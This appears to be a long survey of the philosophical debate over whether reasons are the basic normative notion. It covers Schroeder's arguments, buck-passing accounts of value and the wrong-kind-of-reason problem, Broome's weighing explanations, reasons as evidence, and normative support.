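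Scanlon and Schroeder use "reasons fundamentalism" for different claims. Schroeder uses it for the reasons-first view. Scanlon uses it for the claim that truths about reasons don't reduce to non-normative truths or derive from a prior notion of rationality. Price reports that Scanlon is tempted by the view that reasons explain the other normative notions, but that he argues only for irreducibility. Broome thinks "normative fundamentalism" would have been a better name for Scanlon's claim.

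Philosophers who agree that reasons are the basic normative notion can disagree about whether reasons reduce to something else. Parfit and Schroeder both put reasons first, but Parfit thought that reasons are irreducible and non-natural, while Schroeder's *Slaves of the Passions* (2007) reduces them to desires. As Lord and Sylvan (2019) summarise Schroeder's account in *Reasons*, a fact is a reason for someone to do an act if it explains why the act would promote one of her desires. Scanlon objects that if one man enjoys dancing and another doesn't, the enjoyment is enough to explain why only the first has a reason to go to a dance, and mentioning his desire adds nothing. Whoever is right, both sides can say that what people ought to do depends on their reasons.

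"Analysis" can also mean several things. If the analysis is about meaning, "Nora ought to go" just means that she has most reason to go. In *Reasons First*, Schroeder mentions the idea that reasons have this sort of priority over other normative concepts, and that this explains why the vocabulary of reasons is so useful. Darwall's example of two philosophers who agreed about the reasons but not about the obligation is a problem for this version.

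They are less of a problem for a version of the view that is about properties. People once disagreed about whether water was H2O without misunderstanding the word "water". Similarly, being obligatory might consist in having certain reasons behind it even though this isn't part of what "obligatory" means. *Attitudes and the Normativity of Fittingness* gives the claim that rationality consists in responding to reasons as an example of such an analysis.

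A third version is about grounding, or which facts hold in virtue of which others. It implies that if Nora ought to go, this is at least partly because of facts about her reasons. Schroeder's 2020 paper adopts it because it is the most general. It needs careful wording because facts about reasons are themselves normative, and philosophers usually assume that no fact grounds itself. The claim therefore has to be that facts about reasons ground all *other* normative facts. It is also unclear whether a mixed fact, such as the fact that either it is raining or Nora ought to go, counts as normative.

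These versions need different evidence. Broome uses the example of a magnet. For something to be magnetic is for it to make iron tend to move towards it, so we analyse magnetism by the movement of iron, yet the magnet explains why a particular nail moves. Perhaps, in the same way, Nora's promise explains why she ought to go, yet to be a reason is just to be something that explains an ought. That is roughly Broome's own view. So anyone who puts reasons first has to show more than that reasons explain oughts in particular cases.

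### Schroeder's two arguments

Schroeder has tried to argue for the whole view at once, starting from the assumption that all normative properties ultimately reduce to non-normative ones. If at most one of them reduces directly, and the reason relation is the most likely candidate, then the others probably reduce by way of reasons. But Parfit would reject the assumption that normative properties reduce. Schroeder's 2020 paper therefore compares two arguments that start more modestly. Each is meant to show first that reasons come before ought, and then to extend that result.

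The "classical" argument comes from Ross. For almost any rule about what people ought to do, we can find exceptions by imagining a case in which something else matters too. The exceptions also follow a pattern, in which more important promises need better excuses. Stopping to help someone who has fallen over excuses being a little late for a meeting, but not missing a friend's wedding. If there has been a mass shooting and you are the only emergency doctor available, you may miss either. We should expect this pattern if promises and emergencies provide competing reasons, whereas it would be a coincidence if each promise had a separate rule with its own list of exceptions.

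Schroeder thinks the pattern extends beyond obligation. An excellent pianist may be admirable, but not if he is a jerk. If his talent is extremely rare, he may be admirable even though he is a jerk, but not if he is also a murderer.

But competing values would explain the pattern equally well. Consequentialists who recognise several kinds of good can say that the doctor is choosing between the good of keeping a promise and the greater good of saving lives. To argue against them, Schroeder needs a case in which our reasons don't match the value of the outcomes. Suppose you could prevent two murders by other people, but only by killing an innocent person yourself. Most people think you shouldn't. If only the outcome's value matters, then for them to be right, your killing would have to be more than twice as bad as each of the others, even though it may differ from them only in preventing them.

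Some consequentialists avoid this by saying that each killing is worse *relative to the person who does it*. Schroeder replies that these consequentialists need a separate fact about each person, while a defender of reasons can explain every such case by a single comparison, in which the reason not to kill is stronger than the reason to prevent a killing. This advantage is real but slim, and Schroeder admits that the classical argument has to rely on fine distinctions like this even for the case that should suit it best.

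Schroeder prefers what he calls the "fundamental" argument, which also uses the fact that people can act *for* reasons. But people can't act for every reason they have. If you love surprise parties only when they surprise you, a party waiting for you in the next room is a reason to go in, but you couldn't act on it, because learning of it would spoil the surprise. Schroeder therefore doubts that we can define reasons by their role in deliberation, but he still thinks this role is central to them.

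The argument begins with the difference between doing the right thing and acting well. Kant's shopkeeper gives honest change because it is good for business, so he does the right thing but deserves no moral credit for it. On one account, he would deserve credit if he had acted from a desire to do what is right. Schroeder objects that the same contrast appears where no such desire is plausible. You can fear something frightening for a silly reason, and fearing it well doesn't require a desire to have appropriate fears. In every case, responding well seems to depend on whether the reasons for which you act, feel or believe match the reasons that make your response right.

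Defenders of this account say that a person's *ultimate* motive has to match the *most fundamental* reason for the act, since a superficial match isn't enough. Suppose Alicia gets off her bicycle carefully because she might otherwise knock Bob over. That is a good moral reason to be careful, but she deserves no moral credit if her only concern is that touching him would expose her to germs.

Schroeder thinks ought-first views go wrong here. If a reason is just whatever explains why you ought to do something, the most fundamental reason will be the deepest explanation. That may lie in a moral theory nobody has yet discovered, in which case hardly anybody would ever act well. If facts about reasons come first, the fact that Bob would be hurt can be the most fundamental reason for Alicia to be careful, and whatever explains why this is a reason needn't be a further reason. Alicia can then act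 well without knowing any moral theory.

This argument is ingenious, and it discriminates between rival views better than the classical one does. But Star concludes from the same problem that the facts that make acts right are distinct from the reasons on which good people act. Someone who takes ought to be basic could also say that only some of the facts that explain an ought are reasons, if those facts can be picked out without relying on the notion of a reason. And a philosopher who thinks that reasons depend on value, or on fittingness, can accept the whole argument, because it concerns only reasons and ought. Schroeder allows that the argument may show only that reasons are more basic than many other normative notions.

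*Précis of Reasons First* (Schroeder 2023) explains the slogan that reasons come first as the claim that the reason relation has "analytic and explanatory priority over every other normative property and relation". In a draft from the previous year, Schroeder (2022) notes that this claim is not the thesis of *Reasons First*, despite the title. The book asks why the idea is so much more popular in ethics than in the theory of knowledge. *The Fundamentals of Reasons* (Howard and Schroeder 2024), a guide to the whole debate, also discusses the two roles of reasons, in explaining and in deliberating.

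### Ought, belief and value

Ought is the easiest notion for the view to analyse, at least if the ought-most-reason principle is true and ought just is most reason. This analysis depends on the strengths of reasons, so the view's defenders must either take the basic relation to come in degrees or give a further analysis of strength. Requirement is harder to analyse, as Gert's and Darwall's arguments show.

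The view also requires "reason" to stand for the same relation in "reason for action" and "reason for belief". Schroeder (2018), in *The Unity of Reasons*, observes that if reasons are what is distinctive of normativity, then asking what unifies these two kinds of reason is asking what unifies normativity itself. One proposal is that a reason to listen more carefully is support for the proposition that you ought to listen more carefully. Schroeder points out that your reasons to believe that you ought to listen could outweigh your reasons to believe that you ought not to, even though it makes no difference whether you listen. Reasons-first philosophers have a further motive to avoid this proposal, since it uses "ought" to say what a reason for action is. They would do better to say that believing and acting are both, in a loose sense, things people do, and that reasons support doing them.

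Value is the most discussed case. G. E. Moore thought that goodness was a basic property. Scanlon instead explained goodness in terms of reasons, arguing that to be good is to have *other* properties that provide reasons to respond favourably. If a resort is pleasant, its pleasantness is a reason to visit it. Its goodness is just the fact that it has properties like that, and is not an extra reason. Scanlon called this a "buck-passing" account because it passes the role of providing reasons from goodness to these other properties. In a common simplified form, something is good if and only if there is sufficient reason to have a favourable attitude towards it, such as desire, admiration or respect.

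The idea is older than Scanlon. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2004), in *The Strike of the Demon*, trace it to Franz Brentano, who in 1889 called a thing good when it is correct to love it, and to A. C. Ewing, who in 1947 defined the good as the fitting object of a "pro attitude", meaning any favourable attitude. Its main attraction is that it explains why values should concern us. If a thing's being valuable consists in there being reasons to care about it, we need not explain why valuable things give us such reasons.

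Ross objected that the definition is circular, because to admire something is partly to think it good. Ewing answered that we admire things for their ordinary qualities and needn't first judge that they are good. That seems right about a brave rescue, which people can admire without thinking about goodness. It is harder to say what makes an attitude favourable. There may be reasons to examine a stone or reflect on it, which doesn't make the stone valuable, but if "favourable" means "appropriate to good things", the definition is circular again. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen suggest that we may have to settle for separate analyses of the admirable, the desirable and so on, without a general one.

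### The wrong kind of reason

If an evil demon will torture you unless you admire him, you seem to have an excellent reason to admire him, even though he isn't admirable. In Roger Crisp's version, the demon demands that you prefer a saucer of mud, which doesn't make the mud valuable. The buck-passing account seems to imply that both the demon and the mud are good.

The problem also arises without demons. Many hedonists, who think that only pleasure is good for its own sake, also think that people get more pleasure if they care about knowledge or freedom for its own sake. On their view, there are reasons to favour things that have no value of their own. Hedonism may be false, but the definition of "good" shouldn't make it false. The problem also arises in reverse. If your rich friend would stop being generous once he noticed your envy, you have a reason not to envy him, though his possessions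 are as enviable as ever.

Parfit distinguished reasons that come from facts about an attitude's object from reasons that come from facts about having the attitude. The demon's threat seems to give a reason of the second kind, and a buck-passer could say that only the first kind counts. But Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen argue that we can't keep the two apart. If preferring the mud would save you from pain, then it is a fact about the mud that preferring it would save you from pain. They are more attracted to the idea that a reason of the right kind must also be the ground on which one has the attitude, as when someone admires a rescuer for her courage. This excludes most of the troublesome reasons, but they find special cases in which it fails, and they end by doubting that there is a solution.

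Parfit and Skorupski deny that there are any reasons of the wrong kind. On their view, the demon's threat is a reason to *want* to admire him, or to try to, but not a reason to admire him. The distinction is natural, since the threat could move you to take a pill that made you admire him but could hardly move you to admire him directly.

Schroeder replies that everyone faces this problem, whatever their view of goodness. It is plausible that something is credible if there is enough reason to believe it, yet a bribe to believe a claim doesn't make it credible. So everyone needs to distinguish the right kind of reason from the wrong kind. Schroeder suggests that reasons of the right kind are those that people share because they are engaged in the same activity. In an example from Lord and Sylvan, a Boy Scout called Kenny is tying a half hitch. If the best way to start is to lay the left part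 of the rope over the right, anyone tying a half hitch has a reason to do that. If another boy offers Kenny $20 to tie it wrong, only Kenny has that reason.

Lord and Sylvan, who are sympathetic to the reasons-first view, think that this makes its position worse. Any activity with standards of correctness has reasons of the right kind, however unimportant the standards are. Relative to a bad recipe for *cacio e pepe*, a Roman pasta dish, there may be a reason of the right kind to add extra cheese at the table, but it needn't be a genuine normative reason, even for someone cooking the dish. So the reasons-first philosopher has to say which activities generate genuine reasons and what they have in common. If she appeals to genuine reasons, she assumes what she was supposed to explain, and any other normative notion she appeals to looks at least as basic as reasons. This seems to leave only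 non-normative facts, and it isn't obvious which ones would help.

They consider three ways out:

- A follower of Hume could say that anyone engaged in an activity has a desire that its standards serve, so that all reasons of the right kind are genuine. But people have beliefs without ever having set out to have any, and this view would give ritual killers genuine reasons to follow the rules of their ritual.
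- A "constitutivist" could say that the activities that matter are those that make someone an agent at all, such as believing, desiring and intending. Lord and Sylvan prefer this, though it is unclear that agents have to be capable of admiration. They suggest that admiration may be central to moral agency, or may be a combination of beliefs and desires.
- A primitivist like Parfit could accept the same list of activities as a truth about which reasons there are, and decline to explain it.

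They conclude that very likely either constitutivism is true or the reasons-first view is false. This may be too quick. A primitivist, who thinks the reason relation is basic, already expects to be unable to say in other terms what makes a consideration a genuine reason, so her failure to do so may not count against her view. The drawback is that she also has less to say about why the demon's threat is not a reason to admire him. In *Fittingness First*, McHugh and Way prefer to avoid the problem by taking fittingness, not reasons, to be basic.

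### Whether there are reasons to fear and admire

All these analyses assume that there are reasons for feelings. Barry Maguire, whose work with Snedegar compared reasons with marbles in pans, denied this in the journal *Mind* in 2018. He accepts that fear can fit a dangerous animal and admiration can fit a brave person, but thinks the facts that make feelings fitting don't behave like reasons. Faraci published a reply, *We Have No Reason to Think There Are No Reasons for Affective Attitudes*, with a three-part argument.

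Maguire's first argument is about competition. When his grandmother died after great suffering, it was fitting for him to be both relieved and sad. Even if the two had been equally strong, they wouldn't have cancelled out. Faraci answers that reasons for action compete only when the actions conflict. If one button will save five people and another will save a sixth, and you can push both, the reasons to push them don't compete, but they are still reasons. Maguire could feel both relief and sadness because they were about different aspects of the death. We should expect competition only between, say, being pleased and being displeased about exactly the same thing.

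Maguire's next point is that reasons combine. When a knight faces a dragon with sharp claws and a menacing look, the claws and the look seem to be parts of a single threat rather than two reasons for fear that add up. Faraci replies that they are no more separate as reasons to run away, and nobody doubts that there are reasons to run. Besides, suppose the dragon says that she only wants to be friends. Her claws alone might not outweigh this assurance, and nor might her look, but the two together might. That seems as plausible for fear as for running.

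Finally, Maguire argues that reasons have weights, while a feeling simply is or isn't fitting. On this view, "You have more reason to fear wolves than dogs" means that it is fitting to fear wolves *more*. Faraci points out that reasons for action have weights even though acts, too, are simply permissible or not. And when an act can be done in different amounts, we talk about it as we talk about feelings. For example, once it is settled that you should give to charity, the question is whether there is reason to give $10 or $1,000.

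Faraci's replies are convincing as a defence, because they show that Maguire's contrasts come largely from differences between actions and feelings, not from a difference in what supports them. The friendly dragon example is weaker as positive evidence, because the dragon's claws and promise may be reasons to *believe* that she is or isn't dangerous, rather than reasons for or against fear. Faraci concedes that this is debatable.

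*We have reason to think there are reasons for affective attitudes* (2024) notes that several projects in metaethics depend on the outcome. Faraci thinks that the buck-passing account might survive even if Maguire were right. A judge's careful consistency in sentencing, for example, makes it fitting to admire her, and it becomes a reason when a committee has to decide whether to give her a prize. So perhaps we could analyse value by what makes it fitting to desire a thing, and say that the same facts become reasons whenever we have to decide what to do. This would save a version of the buck-passing account, but not the reasons-first view, because value would then depend on a kind of fittingness that reasons don't explain.

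## Explaining reasons in terms of ought or of normative support

The reasons-first view implies that we cannot explain what a reason is in other normative terms. Several philosophers think we can, and they begin from the close connection between reasons and explanation. In Fogal and Risberg's example, the unnecessary harm that polluting causes is both a reason not to pollute and the reason why polluting is wrong. People switch between these two claims as if they meant the same thing.

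This suggests a simple definition, on which a fact is a reason for someone to do an act if and only if it explains why she ought to do it. Nora's promise would be a reason for her to go to lunch because it explains why she ought to go. Ought would then be more basic than reasons.

The simple definition, on which a reason is a fact that explains why someone ought to do something, has trouble with reasons for acts that people ought not to do. Suppose soda is tasty, but so unhealthy that Nils ought not to drink it. Its taste is still a reason to drink it, but can't explain why he ought to, because it isn't true that he ought to, and only truths have explanations. On the simple definition, a fact would stop being a reason as soon as a stronger reason outweighed it, and Ross would have been wrong to think that a promise is still a reason to do what one promised even when one rightly breaks it.

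Jacob Nebel defends the simple definition by arguing that something can be a reason why Nils ought to drink soda even if it is false that he ought to. The parallel claim is hard to accept outside ethics, since nobody would offer a reason why a bridge collapsed if it was still standing. John Broome instead looks for a less direct link between reasons and ought.

### Broome's weighing explanations

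Broome keeps the simple definition for what he calls pro toto reasons and defines other reasons differently. In one of his examples, which Logins (2022) discusses in *The Explanation View*, you ought to visit Mr Reed because he is the best dentist around. That fact is a pro toto reason to visit him. To someone who already knew how good Mr Reed was, you might instead explain this by saying that you ought to visit the best dentist around, which would also be a pro toto reason. The two reasons don't compete, because they are parts of the same larger explanation.

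Other facts help to explain what a person ought to do without explaining it on their own, and not all of them are reasons. The fact that $2,000 is less than $2,500 might help to explain why Caroline is in debt, and so why she ought to visit the bank, but it isn't a reason to visit the bank. Broome therefore has to say what a contributing fact must do to be a reason. He answers that people commonly explain oughts by what he calls weighing explanations, which have the following form.

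1. Certain facts each have a weight, and each is either for the act or against it.
2. The weights of the facts for the act combine in some way, and so do the weights of the facts against it.
3. If the combined weight for the act is greater, the person ought to do it. Otherwise it is not the case that she ought to.

A pro tanto reason for an act is anything that has the "for" role in an explanation of this form. The explanation may show why the person ought to do the act, why she ought not to, or why neither is true. A reason can therefore be outweighed and still be a reason. For example, a full explanation of why Nils ought not to drink the soda includes its taste, in the "for" role, and the greater weight of the harm to his health. So the taste is a reason for him to drink it.

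Broome compares this with the definition of a force in mechanics. To explain a body's acceleration, physicists ascribe a direction and a strength to certain things, add them as vectors, and divide the total strength by the body's mass. A force is whatever has this role in the explanation. Broome adds that reasons are more like the gravitational and electric fields that create forces than like the forces themselves. He admits that the weights of reasons are vague and needn't combine by addition, and that he doesn't know whether anyone will find a satisfactory account of how they combine.

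The third step compares the reasons for an act only with the reasons against it, so it goes wrong when Nora has three options and the reasons for two of them outweigh the reasons against. Broome could fix this by comparing the balance of reasons across the options, as he does when he defines "most reason".

Broome also does not think that every ought has a weighing explanation. Suppose that people ought to do whatever is best. The good and bad features of each alternative then determine how good it is, and the fact that one alternative is best is a pro toto reason to choose it. In this explanation we weigh goods, not reasons. Broome allows that there may be other kinds of reason, such as those in Horty's theory of default rules.

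### Whether weight is more basic than ought

John Brunero objects that some facts help to explain an ought without being reasons. In Logins's case, you ought to save a drowning toddler, partly because you wouldn't be risking your life. But this doesn't seem to be a reason to save her. The reason is that she is drowning. Kearns and Star, in *Weighing Explanations*, have a similar case in which Jake finds someone who urgently needs to get to hospital, lying next to an unlocked Mercedes with the keys in the ignition. If you knew that Jake had left his own car at home, a bystander could mention the Mercedes to explain why he ought to drive her there. Broome's definition seems to make the Mercedes a pro toto reason, though many philosophers would say that it only enables Jake to help.

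Broome can reply that explanations in general have background conditions, which we don't count as part of what explains. A match lights because someone struck it, and the presence of oxygen is a background condition. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on the distinction between explanation and background, which Broome doesn't define. He also says that a complete explanation is still an explanation, and a complete explanation seems to include the oxygen.

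Brunero's other objection concerns outweighed reasons. Suppose you ought not to go to the seaside because you have broken your leg, even though the weather there is lovely. On Broome's account, the weather has a role in explaining why you ought not to go. Logins imagines someone saying, "I ought not to go, because for one thing the weather is so nice," which sounds like a joke. Broome can agree. A full explanation of why a pair of scales tipped left has to mention the weight in the right-hand pan, but nobody would say that the scales tipped left because of that weight.

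The most serious objection is that Broome leaves weight unexplained. To recognise which facts have the "for" role, we seem to need to know already what it is for a fact to favour an act. Broome says that the structure of the explanation is enough to identify these facts, because the "for" side wins in an explanation of why someone ought to do an act. Kearns and Star ask how we could tell which side wins except by judging which facts count more strongly in favour.

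Fogal and Risberg add that if the weights of reasons explain why Nora ought to go, the fact that she ought to go can't also explain the weights, since two facts can't explain each other. Broome could take weight to be basic, but then he could define a reason as a fact that has normative weight, without mentioning ought.

Broome could perhaps define weight by what would be the case in simpler situations, so that one reason would be weightier than another if the person ought to act on it when only those two were relevant. This would order reasons by strength using only oughts. But Fogal and Risberg object to a similar proposal of Scanlon's on the grounds that definitions by what would be the case are notoriously open to counterexamples. Horty's example of rain and heat shows one way this could go wrong, since removing one fact can change how strongly another counts. Without some such definition,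 Broome has explained which facts are reasons but not how strong they are.

### "Reasoned for" and "oughted for"

Broome thinks English grammar has misled people about what the reasons-first view should say. When Caroline has reason to visit the bank, she stands in a relation to a possible state of affairs, her visiting the bank. English has no convenient word for this relation, so Broome invents one and says that her visiting the bank is "reasoned for" Caroline. Likewise, if she ought to visit the bank, her visiting it is "oughted for" her.

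Both relations link a person to a state of affairs rather than to a kind of act. Broome chooses this because Caroline might also have reason for her account to be in credit, which isn't an act of hers. We can always describe her having reason to do something as her having reason for it to be the case that she does it, but we may not be able to do the reverse.

Broome's definition of a reason develops one that Thomas Nagel gave in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). A reason for Caroline to visit the bank is something that explains why her visiting it is reasoned for her, such as the fact that she needs a loan. We can't define the reasoned-for relation as whatever a reason explains, because reasons explain other things too. The rain that gives you reason to take an umbrella also explains why the streets are wet. So being a reason depends on the reasoned-for relation, and not the other way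 round.

Broome concludes that the best version of the reasons-first view takes as basic the reasoned-for relation rather than the property of being a reason. He thinks Parfit and Scanlon had this in mind when they said that the concept of a reason was indefinable. Defenders of the view must also allow that the relation comes in degrees, so that Caroline's visiting the bank can be more strongly reasoned for her than her staying at home. They can then define ought by saying that for Caroline's visiting the bank to be oughted for her is for it to be more strongly reasoned for her than any alternative.

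On Broome's own view, the oughted-for relation is basic. He defines reasons by their roles in explaining oughts, and then says there is reason for Caroline to visit the bank if there is *a* reason for her to do so. His view uses the same materials as the other view but reverses the order of definition, so the choice between them depends on which definition is correct.

### Whether ought is the same as most reason

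Broome argues from our ordinary concepts that ought can't be defined as most reason. "Most reason" is a superlative, like "tallest", and the concept of ought has no such structure. Broome cites the Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard, who in unpublished letters apparently accepted something like the concept of most reason but rejected that of ought because he saw that they were different. We also ordinarily think that most reason explains ought, and it could hardly do so if the two were the same fact.

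The evidentialists' absolute rule against contradictory beliefs is meant to show the mismatch most clearly. The rule is a pro toto reason and has no weight, since nothing competes with it. Broome finds it strange to say that something without weight gives you *more* reason not to have the beliefs than to have them. He thinks we can tolerably stretch the concept of most reason to cover the case, but the explanation would still go in the wrong direction, because it would explain most reason in terms of ought.

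Someone who identifies ought with most reason can reply that different concepts can refer to the same property. A gas is hot because its molecules are moving fast, yet, roughly speaking, for a gas, being hot just is having fast-moving molecules. People had the concept of heat long before they knew about molecules. If ought is related to most reason in this way, we should expect the concepts to differ and the explanation to sound right.

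There is also a reply about the absolute rule. Many evidentialists deny that the benefits of a belief are reasons to have it, just as Parfit and Skorupski deny that a demon's threat is a reason to admire him. If so, the good that the contradictory beliefs would do doesn't count in favour of having them, while their contradiction counts against it. All the reasons are then on one side, so you have most reason not to have the beliefs, and this explains why you ought not to. The rule seems absolute only because nothing of the right kind could outweigh it. Evidentialists who think that the benefits are reasons but that a rule excludes them can't give this reply, but their view is less common.

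These replies show only that the identity is possible. Scientists had independent evidence that heat was molecular motion, because the theory of molecules explained how gases expand and how heat spreads. Broome argues that we have no comparable evidence about which properties "ought" and "most reason" stand for, so we should depart from the ordinary concepts only if we have some reason to. He grants that we might have to accept the departure if there were no alternative. He prefers his own view because it allows for oughts that don't depend on weighing and can do without the reasoned-for relation. But if he has to take weight as basic, as Fogal and Risberg argue, he loses much of this second advantage.

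### Reasons as evidence

Suppose a reliable book says that you ought to eat cabbage. You could learn from it that you ought to without knowing why, and so without knowing any of your reasons as Broome defines them. Stephen Kearns and Daniel Star think this definition gets reasons wrong, because people use reasons to find out what they ought to do. In *Reasons as Evidence*, they propose that a fact is a reason for someone to do an act if and only if it is evidence that she ought to do it. They argue mainly that the two always go together, although they think the best explanation would be that being a reason to do an act and being evidence that one ought to do it are the same property.

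Kearns and Star's proposal covers belief as well as action. "The wet ground is a reason to believe that it is raining and to carry an umbrella" is good English, though it uses the word "reason" only once. This would be surprising if reasons for belief and reasons for action were quite different things. Most people already think that reasons for belief are evidence, so Kearns and Star extend this view to reasons for action.

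The proposal also explains the strength of reasons, which Broome does not. Evidence is stronger the more it raises the probability of what it supports. If John is in excruciating pain, this makes it much more probable that you ought to help him, whereas his offer of five pounds for your help makes it only slightly more probable. So the pain is a stronger reason. It also outweighs someone else's offer of five pounds not to help him, because it is stronger evidence.

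Many of the objections describe cases where something seems to be evidence but not a reason. If a newspaper reports that people in Africa are starving, the report is evidence that you ought to give money to Oxfam, but the reason seems to be the starvation, not the report. Kearns and Star reply that the report may itself create an obligation, because someone who read it in a reliable newspaper and did nothing might be acting wrongly even if the report was mistaken. They add that starvation, too, only indicates that people are badly off, since one can imagine a world where starving is pleasant and harmless. If we excluded everything that merely indicates what we ought to do, we would exclude most of what we ordinarily call reasons.

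The first reply is plausible for readers who have no other information, but another of Broome's examples, which Logins quotes, is harder for it to explain. A very reliable newspaper says that a minister ought to resign. This could be conclusive evidence that she ought to, but it isn't a reason for her to resign, since showing her the article wouldn't answer her if she asked why she should. The second reply is stronger, though it depends on treating a fact about starvation as no closer to what matters than a report of that fact. Broome could say that in the actual world starvation makes people badly off and a newspaper report doesn't.

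In a stranger case, someone who usually makes good decisions knows that she will do a certain act tomorrow. That she will do it is evidence that she ought to, but it hardly seems to be a reason. Kearns and Star answer that if she knows her ordinary reasons for the act, her prediction adds no independent evidence. The prediction is still a reason, but not one that she can *have*. If she had forgotten her ordinary reasons and remembered only her intention, they think it would make sense for her to treat the prediction as a reason. The distinction between a reason that exists and one that a person has also helps explain a case in which someone has hidden a bomb in John's building. The bomb is a reason for him to leave, and evidence that he ought to, although he has neither the reason nor the evidence.

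There are also apparent reasons to act that aren't evidence that you ought to. In a case from Brunero, which Kearns and Star (2013) answer in *Weighing Reasons*, you are choosing a present for your mother. Your father would be happy if you bought a certain one, which is surely a reason to buy it. But his taste is terrible, and whenever he likes a present there are stronger reasons against buying it. So learning that he likes this one makes it less likely that you ought to buy it.

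Kearns and Star have several replies. One is that evidence can raise the probability that you ought to buy the present and, by more, the probability that you ought not to, because it lowers the probability that it doesn't matter either way. The three probabilities might go, for instance, from 20, 40 and 40 per cent to 25, 70 and 5. This is a good general point, but it doesn't seem to fit the example. If you are certain that you ought not to buy anything your father likes, learning that he likes the present makes the probability that you ought to buy it zero. Kearns and Star can still say that we should measure a reason's strength against only part of your evidence, leaving out what you know about his taste. They admit that it would be good to say more about which part, and acknowledge the worry that a slight reason could come out as a strong one on this approach.

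Broome objects that Kearns and Star confuse finding out what one ought to do with what makes it the case that one ought to do it. He imagines that Professor Brassica writes a book claiming that everyone ought to eat cabbage, and Professor Arnica writes another claiming that Brassica's methods are flawed. Arnica's book weighs against the evidence that you ought to eat cabbage, but it isn't evidence that you ought *not* to eat it. Since reasons for eating cabbage compete with reasons against eating it, Broome concludes that weighing reasons isn't weighing evidence.

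Kearns and Star answer that something other than an opposing reason can weigh against a reason, too. If Stephen is in pain and Daniel has plenty of painkillers, Daniel has a reason to give him some. If Stephen doesn't mind the pain, this counts against Daniel's reason without being a reason to withhold the painkillers. The example is convincing, but most philosophers would say that Stephen's indifference weakens the reason rather than outweighing it, and Kearns and Star themselves compare such facts with undercutting. They also deny that reasons have to determine what people ought to do. That is consistent, but it means giving up the claim that Nora ought to go *because* she has most reason to.

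Their proposal also has to specify which sense of "ought" it uses. Jill, the doctor in Jackson's case, knows that drug A isn't the best drug for her patient, so she has no evidence that she ought, given all the facts, to give it to him. Yet its safety is her best reason for choosing it, so the proposal gives the right result only if the ought is relative to her evidence. But the hidden bomb seems to be evidence only that John ought to leave given all the facts, since nothing he knows suggests that he ought to. Kearns and Star would therefore have to say that "reason" has two senses, one for each sense of "ought". This makes their definition less simple than it looks, though it isn't a special problem for them, since anyone who links reasons to oughts has to match their senses.

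Kearns and Star accept some consequences that their critics would count as refutations. The unlocked Mercedes, a problem case for Broome, counts as a reason on their view too, since it is evidence that Jake ought to drive to the hospital. They say that this isn't too bad. Philosophers still press the underlying complaint. Schneider (2026), in *Reasons as Evidence and the Asymmetry Charge*, argues that reasons and evidence relate differently to the facts about what people ought to do, and behave differently in deliberation. The newspaper cases support the first claim, since once the minister knew what she had done and why it was wrong, she could disregard the article without overlooking any reason to resign.

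### Reasons as sources of support

Fogal and Risberg keep the idea that reasons explain something normative, but they hold that a fact is a reason for an act if it explains why there is a certain amount of normative support for the act. The taste of soda explains why there is some support for drinking it, and its effect on Nils's health explains why there is more support for not drinking it. Both facts are reasons, because there can be support for an act that one ought not to do. The account does not need Broome's two kinds of reason, and a reason's strength is the amount of support it provides.

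By "explains", Fogal and Risberg mean that the fact itself directly and fully makes it the case that the support exists. If something seems true to Jens, that may support his believing it, but the neural state underlying this seeming isn't a further reason to believe it. They can also distinguish what provides support from what merely allows it to be provided, such as Jake's access to a car. And they separate the support a fact provides initially from what is left after other facts have weakened it. If you learn that a friend's testimony is no more reliable than a coin toss, his word is still a reason in the first sense but not in the second.

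The account fits the ought-most-reason principle well. Fogal and Risberg use "normative support" for what people ordinarily call "reason", as a mass noun. So the principle that people ought to do what they have most reason to do means that they ought to do what there is most support for doing. Suppose you ought to give your partner a present because it would make them happy. Their happiness explains why there is support for giving it, and the amount of support, compared with that for the alternatives, explains why you ought to. Their happiness is a reason because it provides support, not the other way around. Facts about what is a reason and facts about what one ought to do therefore have a common source, and neither explains the other.

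This lets Fogal and Risberg agree with Broome that most reason explains ought without agreeing that ought is basic. They can also account for his absolute rule, since they allow that some reasons may provide decisive support that nothing could defeat. But an evidentialist of the kind Broome has in mind, who thinks the rule settles the matter without any comparison, might not accept this description.

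Daniel Wodak's case of "redundant reasons" shows an advantage of Fogal and Risberg's view over Broome's. Suppose you ought to do one act rather than another, and the gods then promise you an eternity of pleasure if you do whatever you ought to do. The reward is an excellent reason to do the act, but it can't explain why you ought to do it, because you will get the reward only *because* you ought to do it. On Fogal and Risberg's view, the act already had the most support, which explains why the gods will reward it, and the reward then adds more support. This is no more circular than someone becoming richer because she is already rich.

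Fogal and Risberg also think their account improves on the reasons-first view, which needs reasons to have strengths. If the basic relation is that of being a reason *of a certain strength*, it involves both a fact and the amount of support the fact provides, and it is natural to explain the relation in terms of these two things. Schroeder tried to explain a reason's weight by further reasons to give it weight in deliberation, but they regard this as counterintuitive and open to counterexamples. Their argument works against views on which the property of being a reason is basic, but it has much less force against the version that Broome thinks best, because the reasoned-for relation, if it comes in degrees, is very close to normative support. The remaining difference is that Fogal and Risberg don't claim that support explains everything else.

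The obvious complaint is that the account is trivial, since "support" may seem to be only another word for favouring. Fogal and Risberg compare it with defining a beer as a serving of beer, which also sounds trivial but correctly implies that one has to understand what beer is to understand what *a* beer is. The comparison is fair, but that definition wouldn't teach anyone what beer is, and Fogal and Risberg say little about what normative support is except that people already have the idea.

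They also have to show that support comes before supporting. Selim Berker points out that in politics it seems to be the other way round, since a bill has support in the Senate because particular senators support it. Fogal and Risberg reply that each senator either votes for a bill or doesn't, so political support consists in a number of supporters, while two weak reasons can provide less support than one strong one. This shows that we can't measure normative support by counting reasons, but not that the amount of support comes first, because one could hold that each fact supports an act to some degree and that the total depends on those degrees. Fogal and Risberg would then have to rely on their argument about strength, and a defender of the reasons-first view can reply that a relation may have a degree without being made up of a fact and an amount.

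Fogal and Risberg deliberately leave other questions open. They don't say whether support reduces to something non-normative, or whether it has the same source for actions as for beliefs. Its source might be value for actions and justification by evidence for beliefs. They don't give a rule for combining the support that several facts provide, though they expect work on causal forces to help. They also don't try to explain value in terms of support, because the demon who demands admiration would be the same problem for that explanation as he is for the buck-passing account.

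## Fittingness, value, or no basic notion at all

The demon who demands admiration is a problem for anyone who explains value in terms of reasons. McHugh and Way respond by taking fittingness as the basic normative notion instead. Fittingness is the relation that admiration has to admirable people and belief has to truths. On their view, something is good if it is fitting to value it, and reasons and oughts are also explained in terms of fittingness.

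### Reasons as premises of good reasoning

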